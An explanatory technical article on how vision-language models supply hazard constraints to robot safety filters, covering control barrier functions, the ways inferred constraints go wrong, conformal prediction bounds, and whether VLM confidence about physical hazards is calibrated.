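# Conformal prediction and calibrated uncertainty for robot safety constraints inferred by vision-language models

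## How does a vision-language model supply constraints to a robot's safety filter, and where can it err?

A safety filter is a program that sits between a robot's planner and its motors. It checks whether each planned action would keep the robot in the safe set, the states in which it breaks no rule, and if not, changes the action as little as possible to keep it there. Engineers have long used such filters to stop machines from hitting walls or one another, and the mathematics behind them is well developed, but someone must first specify the safe set. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pointed out that existing filters assume explicit constraints, meaning rules the robot must follow, and that in practice these are often purely geometric.

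A robot that senses only geometry, for example with a depth camera, can't tell a wet floor from a dry one or an expensive rug from the floor around it. In *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026), a legged robot using geometry alone stepped on the leg of a mannequin in its path. When it also used a vision-language model (VLM), the robot labelled the mannequin "human" and walked around it. A VLM takes images and text as input and returns text. Its training covers so much of what people write and photograph that it can often connect a yellow folding sign with slippery ground, even if no engineer anticipated the sign.

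The model can also be wrong, and the filter enforces its rules either way, so the chance of harm depends on how often those rules fail to match the real dangers. To address these errors statistically, researchers check whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, compare the answers of several models, or apply conformal prediction, which uses labelled past cases to set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate.

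### Constraints from a user's words

Some systems require less of the model. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025), a person could tell a robot to avoid the area surrounded by caution tape. An object detector that accepts free text drew a box in the camera image, and the program used depth readings to project the box onto the floor and added that patch to the states the robot must avoid. The safety filter used Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes the states from which a robot cannot avoid failure whatever it does. In *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025), GPT-4o turned each sentence from the user into a form with fields for the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance and speed limits. It filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user to clarify in the other eight.

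In both systems, a person decides what is dangerous and the software treats that decision as correct. The software must still find the object and mark out a region of the right size, which is difficult. In a simulated home gym, Santos and colleagues got a region 0.83 times the true area from the words "floormat and weights" and 4.04 times the true area from "exercise station". The filter also needed about three seconds to incorporate a new rule. When the command came too late, the robot entered the forbidden area and could only leave it as fast as possible. Santos and colleagues called calibrating the VLM's output crucial for reliable constraint inference.

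Brunke and colleagues had already removed the user from this step for a robot arm. Their language model received a list of the objects in the scene and the name of the object in the gripper, and inferred, for example, that a cup of water should not pass above a laptop. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presented CORE, a system for mobile robots that infers the rule directly from the camera image.

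### Four steps in a hospital corridor

Ravichandran and colleagues simulated a delivery robot driving down a hospital corridor, where its planned path crosses the floor beside a wet-floor sign. They chose the goal position to draw the robot into the wet area.

First, the VLM names the hazard and a spatial rule. The study used Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Its instructions describe general categories, such as objects that make their surroundings dangerous, but don't mention wet-floor signs. The model must answer using objects and four spatial operators: ON a surface, NEAR an object, AROUND an object, and BETWEEN several objects. For the corridor, a good answer marks ON(floor) as safe and AROUND(wet floor sign) as unsafe.

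A segmentation model, which assigns image pixels to named objects, then finds the sign and the floor in the image. Because the rule concerns the area around the sign, the program widens the sign's outline by a fixed number of pixels. It then subtracts the widened shape from the floor. The remaining pixels represent safe floor, though so far only in image coordinates.

The program uses depth data to project each pixel to a point in space, then sorts the points into a floor grid with cells 20 centimetres wide. A cell counts as safe if at least half the points that have fallen into it are labelled "safe". For every robot position x, the program then computes h(x), the distance to the edge of the safe region, which is positive inside the region and negative outside. The safe region in the grid is an estimate of the true safe set, which depends on where the water is.

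In the last step, the filter uses h and the planned action to compute the action that the motors will carry out. This takes about 0.04 seconds on average, compared with 4.4 seconds for the VLM and 0.75 for segmentation and projection. The VLM's delay matters because the program also discards depth points closer than 3 metres or farther than 7. At the robot's top speed of 0.35 metres per second, the sign stays in the usable range for about eleven seconds, long enough for two or three VLM answers.

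### Why the filter keeps the robot inside the set

The function h does its work as a control barrier function (CBF), the tool that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey. A CBF is non-negative exactly on the safe set, and the filter limits how fast it may decrease. Write the robot's motion as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, u the action, f the motion that happens without any action and g the effect of the action. If u₀ is the action the planner wants, the filter solves this problem at every control step:

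minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over u, subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −a(h(x))

The first part minimizes the change to the plan. In the second part, the left-hand side is the rate at which h changes when the robot takes action u. On the right, a is a strictly increasing function with a(0) = 0, so −a(h) limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as the robot nears the edge. At the edge, h and the limit are both zero, so the robot may move along the boundary or turn back but may not cross it.

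Ravichandran and colleagues used a(h) = 0.25h, with h in metres. Two metres from the edge, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second, which is above its top speed, so the filter leaves the plan unchanged. The filter begins to slow a head-on approach at 1.4 metres, and at 0.4 metres it allows only 0.1 metres per second. Under this rule the robot can lose at most about 22% of its remaining distance each second, so it never reaches the edge. If a disturbance pushes the robot past the edge, h becomes negative and the same inequality forces h to rise, which drives the robot back in. Ames and colleagues state the general theorem that any sufficiently smooth controller keeps the system in the set forever if it always satisfies the inequality, the system starts in the set, and h has a non-zero slope at the boundary.

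The theorem also requires that some permitted action exist at every moment. A slow robot that can stop at once can always meet this condition by standing still, but a fast or heavy robot may not be able to. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, notes that a robot's speed or heading can make a collision unavoidable while the robot is still some distance from the obstacle. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds two practical requirements, fresh estimates of the robot's state and a fallback for when the optimisation finds no solution. A filter that builds h while the robot drives also needs what Ravichandran and colleagues call safe initialization, which means that no map update may suddenly mark the robot's current position as unsafe.

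All these conditions concern the robot and the function h. The proof goes through just as well for a badly drawn set.

### Four ways to get the set wrong

A missed hazard is a real danger for which the system produces no adequate constraint. This happened in one of the five trials of the hospital task. The sign was clearly visible in the input image, but the VLM listed only a trash can and a table as obstacles and marked the floor as safe. Its justification ended with "AROUND is not needed as there are no hazards or social entities." After such an answer, h is positive over the wet patch, so the planned action satisfies the inequality and the filter passes it on unchanged. The filter can also pass unsafe actions while it waits for a late answer. In the failures that Ravichandran and colleagues traced to the VLM in simulation, the VLM eventually answered correctly, but too late to prevent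 the unsafe behaviour.

Newer models miss fewer hazards, though not reliably. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hazards in tabletop scenes, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a menu of predefined functions to call. GPT-6 missed 2.5% of hazards with the prompt and 3.8% with the menu, Claude Fable 5.1 missed 6.3% and 10.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 0.7% and 23.6%. A miss rate therefore applies only to a particular model queried in a particular way, and should be measured again if either changes.

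A spurious constraint is a rule imposed where there is no danger, and some models produce many of them. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) reports a test on 355 pairs of construction images, with a worker near an excavator in one image and outside its operating zone in the other. Qwen2.5-VL classified only 92 of the 355 distant workers as safe. InternVL3.5 output "hazard" for all 710 images, so it missed no hazards but is useless as a source of constraints. Brunke and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem when they asked GPT-4o for all constraints at once. Only 29% of the constraints it produced were correct, though it found 78% of the true ones. Asking about one object and relation at a time, after some prompt tuning, raised these figures to 60% and 99%.

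The filter treats a spurious constraint like any other, so the robot takes a detour or stops at the edge of an imaginary hazard, and usually the result is an unfinished task. Oversized regions have a similar effect. When Feng and colleagues ran the bounding-box method of Santos and colleagues on instructions to avoid some object or area, over-conservative perception kept the robot from its goal in 45% of trials, compared with 5% with their own tighter outlines. A false constraint can also be harmful. If one appears under the robot, it breaks the safe-initialization assumption, and the filter may push the robot out of a place where it was safe. Several false constraints at once can leave the robot with no permitted action.

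The system can also misplace a hazard that the model has named correctly. The segmentation model may outline the wrong object, the depth camera may misjudge the distance, or the robot's estimate of its own position may drift. The filter then blocks a safe stretch of corridor and lets the robot drive through the water, so one error causes both a missed hazard and a spurious constraint. This was the larger problem on real hardware. Ravichandran and colleagues ran 30 trials on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot with noisy and sparse depth readings, and 26 succeeded. They attributed one of the four failures to an over-cautious rule from the VLM and the other three to misplaced constraints and faulty detections.

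The last error is to identify and locate the hazard correctly but give it too small a margin. A sign marks a wet area without showing how far it extends, so a person or the system has to choose a distance. The corridor example uses a dilation kernel of 50 pixels, which widens the outline by about 25 pixels on each side regardless of how far the water has spread. The width of floor this covers depends on the camera and the distance to the sign. For the simulated camera, it is about 0.27 metres sideways when the sign is 3 metres away and 0.64 metres when it is 7 metres away. For the camera on the Spot, the same setting gives 0.14 and 0.32 metres.

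Other systems set the margin by the obstacle's label, so a wrong label gives a wrong margin. *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home robot that should keep well clear of a moving person, moderately clear of a slippery bathtub, and merely avoid bumping into a sofa. On the paper's four-legged robot, the model's top guess at an obstacle's label was right 58% of the time. The filter does not compensate for such errors. It changes the plan as little as the inequality allows, so a planner that pushes toward the hazard will bring the robot right up to the edge of the region on the map, and any shortfall in the margin reduces the real clearance by the same amount.

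### Which part can have which guarantee

A deterministic guarantee holds whenever its assumptions hold, while a statistical guarantee holds in a stated share of cases, say at least 90%. The statistical guarantee also usually depends on new cases resembling those used to set the bound.

The filter can have a deterministic guarantee, and the experiments agree with the theory. Ravichandran and colleagues attributed every failure in their 60 simulated and 30 hardware trials to the rule or its placement, and none to enforcement. Brunke and colleagues recorded no violations in 40 teleoperated runs with their full filter, while without any filter the arm broke some constraint for up to 70% of the time in certain scenes. However, the system itself had generated the rules in force, so a danger missing from them could not have shown up as a violation.

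No comparable theorem is available for the VLM, the segmentation model or the depth estimate. No equation connects "slippery" to pixel values, so the only way to learn how often these parts are right is to test them on labelled cases. Gemma 3, for instance, identified unsafe regions correctly on 85% of a set of 100 images, but turning that result into a guarantee about a new corridor requires further assumptions. The robot avoids the water only if the estimated safe set excludes it and the filter keeps the robot inside that set, so the system as a whole can have at best a statistical guarantee, such as CORE's, which covers 90% of trajectories.

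Wang and colleagues' system keeps a set of plausible labels for each obstacle and applies the widest clearance that any of them requires. The sets contained the true label 90.73% of the time on a real robot, against a target of 90%. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the robot detects obstacles reliably, that an expert eventually supplies the true labels, and that the object's category is already in the robot's dictionary, which starts out empty. A robot that meets its first wet-floor sign may therefore leave no clearance beyond the sign's physical outline.

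## How does conformal prediction turn a model's score into a bound on its errors?

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a prediction set, a group of answers that contains the true one at a rate the user chooses in advance. Wang and colleagues' sets of plausible obstacle labels are an example. Vovk, Gammerman and others developed the method in the late 1990s (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). The full version retrains the model for every candidate answer, which is impractical for a large VLM. Split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, avoids this retraining and needs only a calibration set of labelled cases not used in training.

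### From scores to a threshold

Conformal prediction starts from a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is high when the answer y poorly fits the model's output for the scene x. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to y. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used this score in *Robots That Ask For Help*, where a language model picked a robot's next step from five options.

To calibrate, compute the score of the true answer in each of the n labelled cases and sort the n scores. With α as the allowed error rate, the threshold q is the k-th smallest score, where

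k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new scene, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is at or below q.

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to miss at most 5% of hazards. She photographs 99 corridors that each contain a hazard and asks a VLM for the probability that each scene is hazardous. A scene's score is one minus that probability, so a probability of 0.97 gives a score of 0.03. Here k = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.88, the robot will include "hazard" among its possible answers whenever the model gives it a probability of at least 0.12. The robot will then impose a constraint even when the model rates "no hazard" as much more likely.

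### Why the bound holds

The proof uses only the order of the scores. The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. When the score of a new hazard scene joins the 99 calibration scores, it is therefore equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, if no two scores are equal.

The robot admits "hazard" in the new scene exactly when the new score has rank 95 or lower. If at most 94 old scores lie below it, it can't be greater than the 95th smallest old score. If 95 or more lie below it, it must be greater. So the probability of admitting the true answer, known as the coverage, is 95 in 100. In general,

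P(the set contains the true answer) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by less than 1/(n + 1), so the method is barely more conservative than necessary.

The n + 1 matters most for small calibration sets. With 20 scenes, a new score has 21 possible ranks, so for 95% coverage the formula sets the threshold at the 20th smallest score, which gives coverage of 20/21, or 95.2%. Using n instead of n + 1 would set the threshold at the 19th smallest score, which gives only 19/21, or 90.5%.

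The argument does not depend on how the model arrives at its scores. The model can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, and the engineer does not have to assume any particular distribution of hazards. If the model often gives real hazards a low probability, the calibration scores are high, which raises the threshold, and the robot then includes "hazard" in its prediction set at lower probabilities.

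The argument requires the new scene to be exchangeable with the old ones, which fails if the robot moves to a building unlike those in the photographs. The engineer must also fix the score before she looks at the calibration set. In an exercise set by Angelopoulos and colleagues, a user compares two models on the calibration data, keeps the better one and computes the threshold from the same data. The guarantee no longer holds, because the chosen model's scores on those cases are likely to be better than its scores on new ones. Choosing between two prompts in this way would also break the guarantee. The labels have to be right as well. If the person labelling the photographs overlooked a patch of water, the bound applies to how often the robot will agree with that person, not how often it will avoid water.

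### How many hazards a calibration set needs

The k-th smallest score exists only if k is at most n, which requires n ≥ 1/α − 1. For a 5% error rate, this means at least 19 scenes. With 18, k is ⌈19 × 0.95⌉ = 19, but there are only 18 scores. The method then sets the threshold to infinity and admits every answer for every scene, which satisfies the bound but doesn't help the robot choose between answers.

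For an error rate of one in a thousand, the engineer needs at least 999 scenes with a hazard. With exactly 999, the threshold is the largest score among them. A single hazard that the model almost entirely overlooked would push the threshold close to 1, and the robot would treat nearly every scene as dangerous.

These are counts of hazards, and hazards may be rare. If one corridor scene in a thousand contains a wet floor, collecting 999 wet floors takes about a million scenes. Staging them or rendering them in a simulator takes much less work, but the proof then applies to new hazards only if they are exchangeable with the artificial ones. The data needed for a small α are therefore hardest to get for rare and serious hazards, where a small α is most desirable.

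### One calibration set, used for months

The 95% in the theorem is marginal coverage, an average over both the calibration set and the new scene. To get this guarantee for every new scene, the engineer would have to take 99 fresh photographs each time. In practice, she calibrates once and the robot uses the same threshold for months. If her 99 corridors happened to be easy, the threshold will be too low, and the robot will miss more than 5% of hazards for as long as it uses that threshold.

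Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out how large this risk is. The result requires independent cases from one distribution, a stronger condition than exchangeability. If there are no ties, the long-run coverage of a fixed threshold then varies from one calibration set to another according to a Beta distribution, a standard distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1. With v = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋, where these brackets mean rounding down, the guarantee for a single calibration set is

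coverage ≥ Beta⁻¹(δ; n + 1 − v, v), with probability 1 − δ

Here Beta⁻¹(δ; a, b) is the value that a Beta variable with parameters a and b falls below with probability δ. For the 99 corridors, v is 5 and coverage follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution. Mean coverage is 95%, but one calibration set in ten gives coverage below 92.1%, and one in a hundred gives less than 88.7%.

Coverage varies less when the calibration set is larger. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) suggests about 1,000 cases for most purposes, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%.

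The engineer can also calibrate for a stricter error rate than she needs, as Ren and colleagues did with 400 cases and δ = 0.01. To be 99% sure of at least 95% coverage with 400 cases, she would use the 390th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 381st, which means calibrating for an error rate of about 2.7%. With only 99 cases, she would have to use the largest score.

### No guarantee for a single corridor

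Even when the threshold is fixed and its coverage is 95%, that figure is an average over scenes. The robot might find every hazard in bright corridors and miss most of those in dim ones. Scene-conditional coverage would be better, because it would guarantee a 95% chance that the prediction set includes the true answer in the particular corridor the robot is driving down. No method can provide this guarantee in a useful form without further assumptions about the data.

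To see why, suppose a method guaranteed 95% coverage for every individual scene, whatever the distribution of scenes and answers. It is given an image of a dry, empty corridor, for which "exposed cable" or any other hazard would be a wrong answer. Imagine a second world that differs from ours only in that, once in a million scenes, the camera produces exactly this image and there really is an exposed cable. In that world, the method must include "exposed cable" in its set of answers for this image at least 95% of the time.

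But fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 99 calibration scenes from the second world will include the special case. The calibration data will nearly always look just as they would in our world, so the method must behave almost the same in both. As we make the special case rarer, the difference shrinks to nothing. The method must therefore admit "exposed cable" for the empty corridor at least 95% of the time in our world too, and the same reasoning applies to every other wrong answer.

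With ten possible answers, the average set would contain at least 9.5 of them. A robot without a camera could do equally well by including all ten answers 95% of the time and none the rest of the time. The proof assumes that the exact same image almost never recurs, which holds for camera images. If a robot saw only the same few scenes, repeated exactly, it could calibrate separately for each.

*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding et al., 2023) adds that such a percentage is hard to interpret for images anyway. A picture of a dog always has the true label "dog", so once the threshold is fixed, the set for that picture either contains that label or doesn't.

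The engineer can get guarantees for groups of scenes. She can divide corridors into bright and dim before she calibrates, then compute each group's threshold from its own cases. If she can't say in advance which groups matter, she can lower the overall error rate. At an error rate of 0.5%, no group that makes up at least 10% of scenes can have an error rate above 5%, even if all the errors fall in that group. This takes at least 199 calibration scenes and produces larger sets. For numerical predictions, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a method with a guarantee for every group of that size can't, in general, do much better than this crude approach.

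### Hazard types that the average hides

For a safety filter, the most important way to break down coverage is by type of hazard. Overall coverage is the average of the coverage for each type, weighted by how common the type is. A robot could therefore meet a 95% target while missing every instance of a type that accounts for 5% of hazard scenes, if it caught all the others. In a less extreme case, overall coverage is also 95% if the robot catches 99% of wet floors, which make up 90% of the hazards, but only 59% of trailing cables, which make up the other 10%.

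Real classifiers show gaps this large. Ding and colleagues calibrated an image classifier for 90% coverage on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and measured 89.8% overall. Coverage was 99.2% for flamingos but 50.8% for water jugs. The classifier tends to give the true label a lower probability on some classes than on others, so a single shared threshold produces different coverage for different classes.

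Class-conditional calibration fixes this by computing each class's threshold from that class's calibration cases alone. The rank argument then applies within each class, so the sets contain the true answer at least 95% of the time for wet floors and cables separately. The engineer with her 99 corridors used a simple form of this method. She calibrated only on scenes with a hazard, which bounded the rate of missed hazards. If she had mixed in thousands of empty corridors, her 95% would mostly have reflected how well the robot recognises empty corridors.

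In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew a simulated car's planned path onto its camera image and asked a VLM whether the path was safe, meaning that following it for 2.5 seconds would not cause a collision. About 16% of the test images showed unsafe paths. With a target of 90% and one threshold for both answers, their monitor caught 70.9% of the unsafe paths using Qwen3-VL and 66.7% using Cosmos-Reason2. With a separate threshold for each answer, it caught 89.6% and 88.4%.

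The full method also gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the current one. Without this weighting, the separate thresholds caught only 77.5% and 80.5% of unsafe paths. Such a large shortfall would be very unlikely with exchangeable data, but the images came from only 30 driving scenarios, and the researchers tested on scenarios they had kept out of the calibration set. The figures near 90% are therefore encouraging, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them, and Marques and colleagues say they are sensitive to the weighting settings.

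Class-conditional calibration also needs a lot of data. Each class needs its own 19 cases for a 5% error rate, so twenty types of hazard need at least 380. With 19 cases, a class still has a 13.5% chance of coverage below 90%, so on average nearly three of the twenty types would fall below that level.

To reduce the data needed, Ding and colleagues group classes with similar scores and compute one threshold per group. This works well if the classes in a group are alike, but a class with too few cases can't be matched to any group. As *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) explains, such a class receives the threshold computed from all the calibration cases, which is the shared threshold that grouping was meant to avoid.

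Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, looked for compromises in plant and animal identification, where some species have only a few photographs. One of their methods divides the model's probability for each class by how common the class is, so that rare classes enter the sets more easily. Another takes a weighted average of the shared threshold and the class's own threshold, which weakens the overall guarantee to 1 − 2α. Both methods can improve coverage of rare classes, but neither guarantees coverage for any particular class. A hazard with five labelled examples can have a 95% guarantee only if the robot assumes the hazard is present in every scene.

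### Valid bounds that are useless

A bound on missed hazards does not limit false alarms. Suppose a model's scores for "hazard" have the same distribution in hazardous and safe scenes. Calibration will still find a threshold that admits "hazard" in 95% of hazardous scenes, but that threshold will also admit it in 95% of safe ones. If a model calls everything hazardous, as InternVL3.5 did with the construction images, and also gives every image the same score, the threshold will equal that score. "Hazard" will then be admitted in every scene, and the robot will never move.

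Marques and colleagues came close to this when they used the models' own probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" as the score. The calibrated monitor caught more than 99% of unsafe paths with either model, but it also raised an alarm on 95.6% of safe paths with Qwen3-VL and 99.0% with Cosmos-Reason2. Without calibration, Qwen3-VL raised almost no false alarms but caught only 4.6% of unsafe paths. Calibration can reduce one kind of error by increasing the other, but it can't add information that the score lacks.

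The researchers got a better score from the same models by training a small linear classifier on the models' internal activations just before the answer. They trained it on 19,528 labelled images, separate from those used to set the final thresholds. At the same coverage of just under 90%, this score reduced false alarms to 51.8% of safe paths for Qwen3-VL and 44.5% for Cosmos-Reason2, so a car that braked at every alarm would still brake for about half of its safe paths.

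When there are more than two possible answers, a poor score produces large prediction sets. A robot that has to respect every constraint in such a set may find no way to its goal. Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, point out that rewording a prompt can also change a VLM's scores, so a weak answer may enter the set because one phrasing raised its score. They score each answer by how consistently it ranks near the top over repeated runs, which keeps the coverage guarantee and gives smaller sets when the variation across runs is informative.

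## Can a vision-language model's own confidence about a physical hazard be trusted?

A conformal threshold is only as useful as the score it is applied to, and the obvious score for a VLM is its own confidence. If that confidence were calibrated, so that about 80% of the judgments given 80% confidence were right, an engineer might hope to use it directly and skip the labelled corridors. Few researchers have tested whether it is calibrated for physical hazards. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems and general questions about images, so applying it to wet floors is partly inference.

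### Ways to get a confidence value

The method that takes the least computation is to ask a multiple-choice question, such as whether the floor ahead is (A) safe or (B) hazardous, and read the probability that the model gives to the token "B". A token is a word or piece of a word, and a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. One query yields a finely graded number. The engineer needs access to token probabilities, which she has if she runs an open model but may not have if she rents a commercial one. Fixed options also prevent the probability of one hazard from being split between wordings such as "wet floor" and "slippery floor", as happens with free text.

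She can instead ask the model for a percentage or a score from 0 to 10. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens to the answer. But a score with eleven possible values produces many ties, and all tied scenes fall on the same side of a conformal threshold.

Repeated sampling also needs only the model's text output. The engineer asks the same question ten times with some randomness in the output, and if eight answers are "hazard", the confidence is 0.8. At the speed of the VLM in the hospital corridor, ten answers in sequence would take 44 seconds, about four times as long as the sign stayed in the usable range. Running the queries in parallel saves time but not computation. If the model makes the same mistake every time, this method gives the wrong answer full confidence.

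An ensemble varies the prompt or the model between queries. Ren and colleagues used one as a baseline for KnowNo, their robot planner. Averaging the members' probabilities requires access to them, whereas counting their answers requires only text. An ensemble of different models also takes up more memory than a single model.

The last method uses a model such as OpenAI's CLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors, called embeddings, and places matching pairs close together. The score is the distance between the embeddings of the camera image and the phrase "a slippery floor". This is fast and needs no token probabilities. Conformal prediction can use the distance directly, but calibration requires first fitting a function that converts it to a probability. Because the score measures resemblance to a phrase, a dry floor with a warning sign may match "a slippery floor" better than an unmarked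 puddle does.

### Measuring calibration on ten scenes

Researchers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE). They group judgments with similar confidence into bins, take the gap between average confidence and observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (bin size / N) × |observed frequency − average confidence|

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (c − y)² over all N judgments, where c is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better for both measures.

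Suppose a VLM gives the probability of a hazard in ten scenes, five of which contain one.

| Probability of a hazard | Scenes | Scenes with a hazard | Observed frequency | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.84 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.14. The squared errors add up to 2.20, so the Brier score is 0.22.

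A program that outputs 0.5 for every scene without using the image would have a perfect ECE of 0, because half the scenes contain a hazard. Its Brier score would be 0.25, slightly worse than the VLM's, because the Brier score also depends on how well the probabilities separate hazardous scenes from safe ones. AUROC measures only this separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous scene gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. The VLM's AUROC is 0.74, and the program's would be 0.5, the same as guessing. Studies of question answering compute AUROC in the same way but compare right answers with wrong ones.

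### Stated confidence and the model's own reasoning

Without special training, a model's stated confidence can be very unreliable. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on thirteen sets of visual questions, many of them mathematical. The model answered 52% correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.421 and an AUROC of 0.524. Removing the images from one set made its problems unanswerable, but the model's average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.70.

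A model can give a wrong answer because it misread the image or because it reasoned badly, and a single confidence score doesn't show which. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained a model to describe the image, reason to an answer, and give separate confidence scores for the description and the reasoning. They combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower score than an ordinary average is. For example, a visual confidence of 0.2 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9 combine to 0.33, while their ordinary average is 0.55.

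The researchers used reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers and a penalty equal to the squared error of the combined confidence. They had no labels for whether a description was correct, so they trained visual confidence against a substitute that combined two measures. The first was how far the probabilities of the words in the description shifted when 80% of the image was masked. A large shift suggests that the description depends on the image. The second was how strongly the model favoured particular words. Splitting the confidence in two without this substitute lowered ECE only from 0.167, the best result of any earlier method, to 0.164. The full method reached 0.098 and raised AUROC to 0.763. With the images removed, the trained model's average confidence fell to 0.22.

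Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, then examined what such confidence depends on. They took answers to mathematical image problems from the original 4B model and the VL-Calibration version, replaced one part of each answer with an alternative, and asked for the confidence again. Replacing the image description left the spread of confidence scores almost unchanged in about 40% of comparisons for the original model and 82–90% for the calibrated one. Replacing the reasoning had more effect, leaving the spread almost unchanged in 18–23% of comparisons for the original model and 34–48% for the calibrated one.

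In a second test, the researchers hid some or all of the model's written answer from it. Confidence fell modestly as they hid up to three quarters of the text, then rose again when they hid all of it. They also measured how confidence changed where the model had written phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". The original model's confidence moved by at most 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 78.5% of these cases, and neither model showed a consistent drop.

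Some of the replacement texts may have been as good as the originals, in which case there was no reason to expect the model's confidence to change. To rule this out, Yang and colleagues built pairs of answers that differed by one deliberate error. The 8B model's confidence was on average only 0.084 higher for the answer without the error. After calibration training, this difference fell to 0.065, even though the training had cut ECE from 0.402 to 0.081.

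The two studies are compatible. Calibrated confidence drops sharply without the image, so it depends on the image, but it depends little on what the model has written about the image. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can achieve a low ECE by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty. Such confidence is still informative, as the AUROC of 0.763 shows, but it is poorly suited to catching an individual oversight. When Gemma 3 left the wet-floor sign out of its answer in the hospital trial, its confidence could still have been high if it was based on how easy corridors usually are. This is a guess, since Yang and colleagues tested mostly mathematics problems and only models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, nearly all from one family.

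### Tests closer to a robot

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models that turn images and instructions directly into motor commands. Many of these models encode a movement as tokens, so before the robot moved, the researchers averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens and treated the average as the chance of completing the task. They tested 22 combinations of models and task sets, with 500 simulated episodes for each. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. OpenVLA had the highest error, on a task set where it succeeded 53% of the time.

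Zollo and Zemel also had GPT-4o-mini write 20 rewordings of each instruction and averaged the confidence over them, while the robot still acted on the original wording. On one set of tasks, this reduced OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053, but its Brier score only fell from 0.150 to 0.145. Gains for the other models were smaller, and MolmoAct's ECE rose very slightly. Rewording did more to correct the overall level of confidence than to separate successes from failures.

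Calibration also changed over the course of an episode. It improved until about halfway through and then stalled or got worse, partly because a model can have high confidence in its next movement after the task has failed. The study provides little evidence about hazards because it measured task success, and a robot can break a safety rule while completing its task.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tested eleven VLMs' judgments about safety in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*. They showed the models 500 simulated images of a robot arm at a table, each with a rule such as "avoid the wine bottle". In half of the images, the robot or something it had moved was touching a forbidden object, or a forbidden object had toppled. The models only had to judge whether the robot had broken the stated rule, not work out what was dangerous.

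Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the best overall accuracy, detecting 56.4% of violations and correctly passing 95.2% of safe images. GPT-5.5 detected 52.8% of violations. Qwen3-VL-8B labelled every image safe, while RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6% of violations but also flagged 64.4% of safe images. Giving the models ten consecutive frames didn't help, and Gemini detected only 37.6% of the sequences that contained a violation. Newer models may do better. GPT-6 missed few hazards in the tabletop tests of Sosa Guzmán and colleagues, though detecting a hazard is a different task from detecting contact.

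Tabbara and colleagues also asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in their prompts, but do not report whether it matched accuracy. Other benchmarks focus mainly on what models recognise and do. *HomeSafeBench* (2025) reports that VLMs are still much worse than people at finding hazards in homes, and *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests how sixteen models respond to risk on 1,632 tasks. Whether stated confidence about physical hazards is calibrated therefore has to be inferred from the studies of general visual questions, which give little reason to rely on that confidence.

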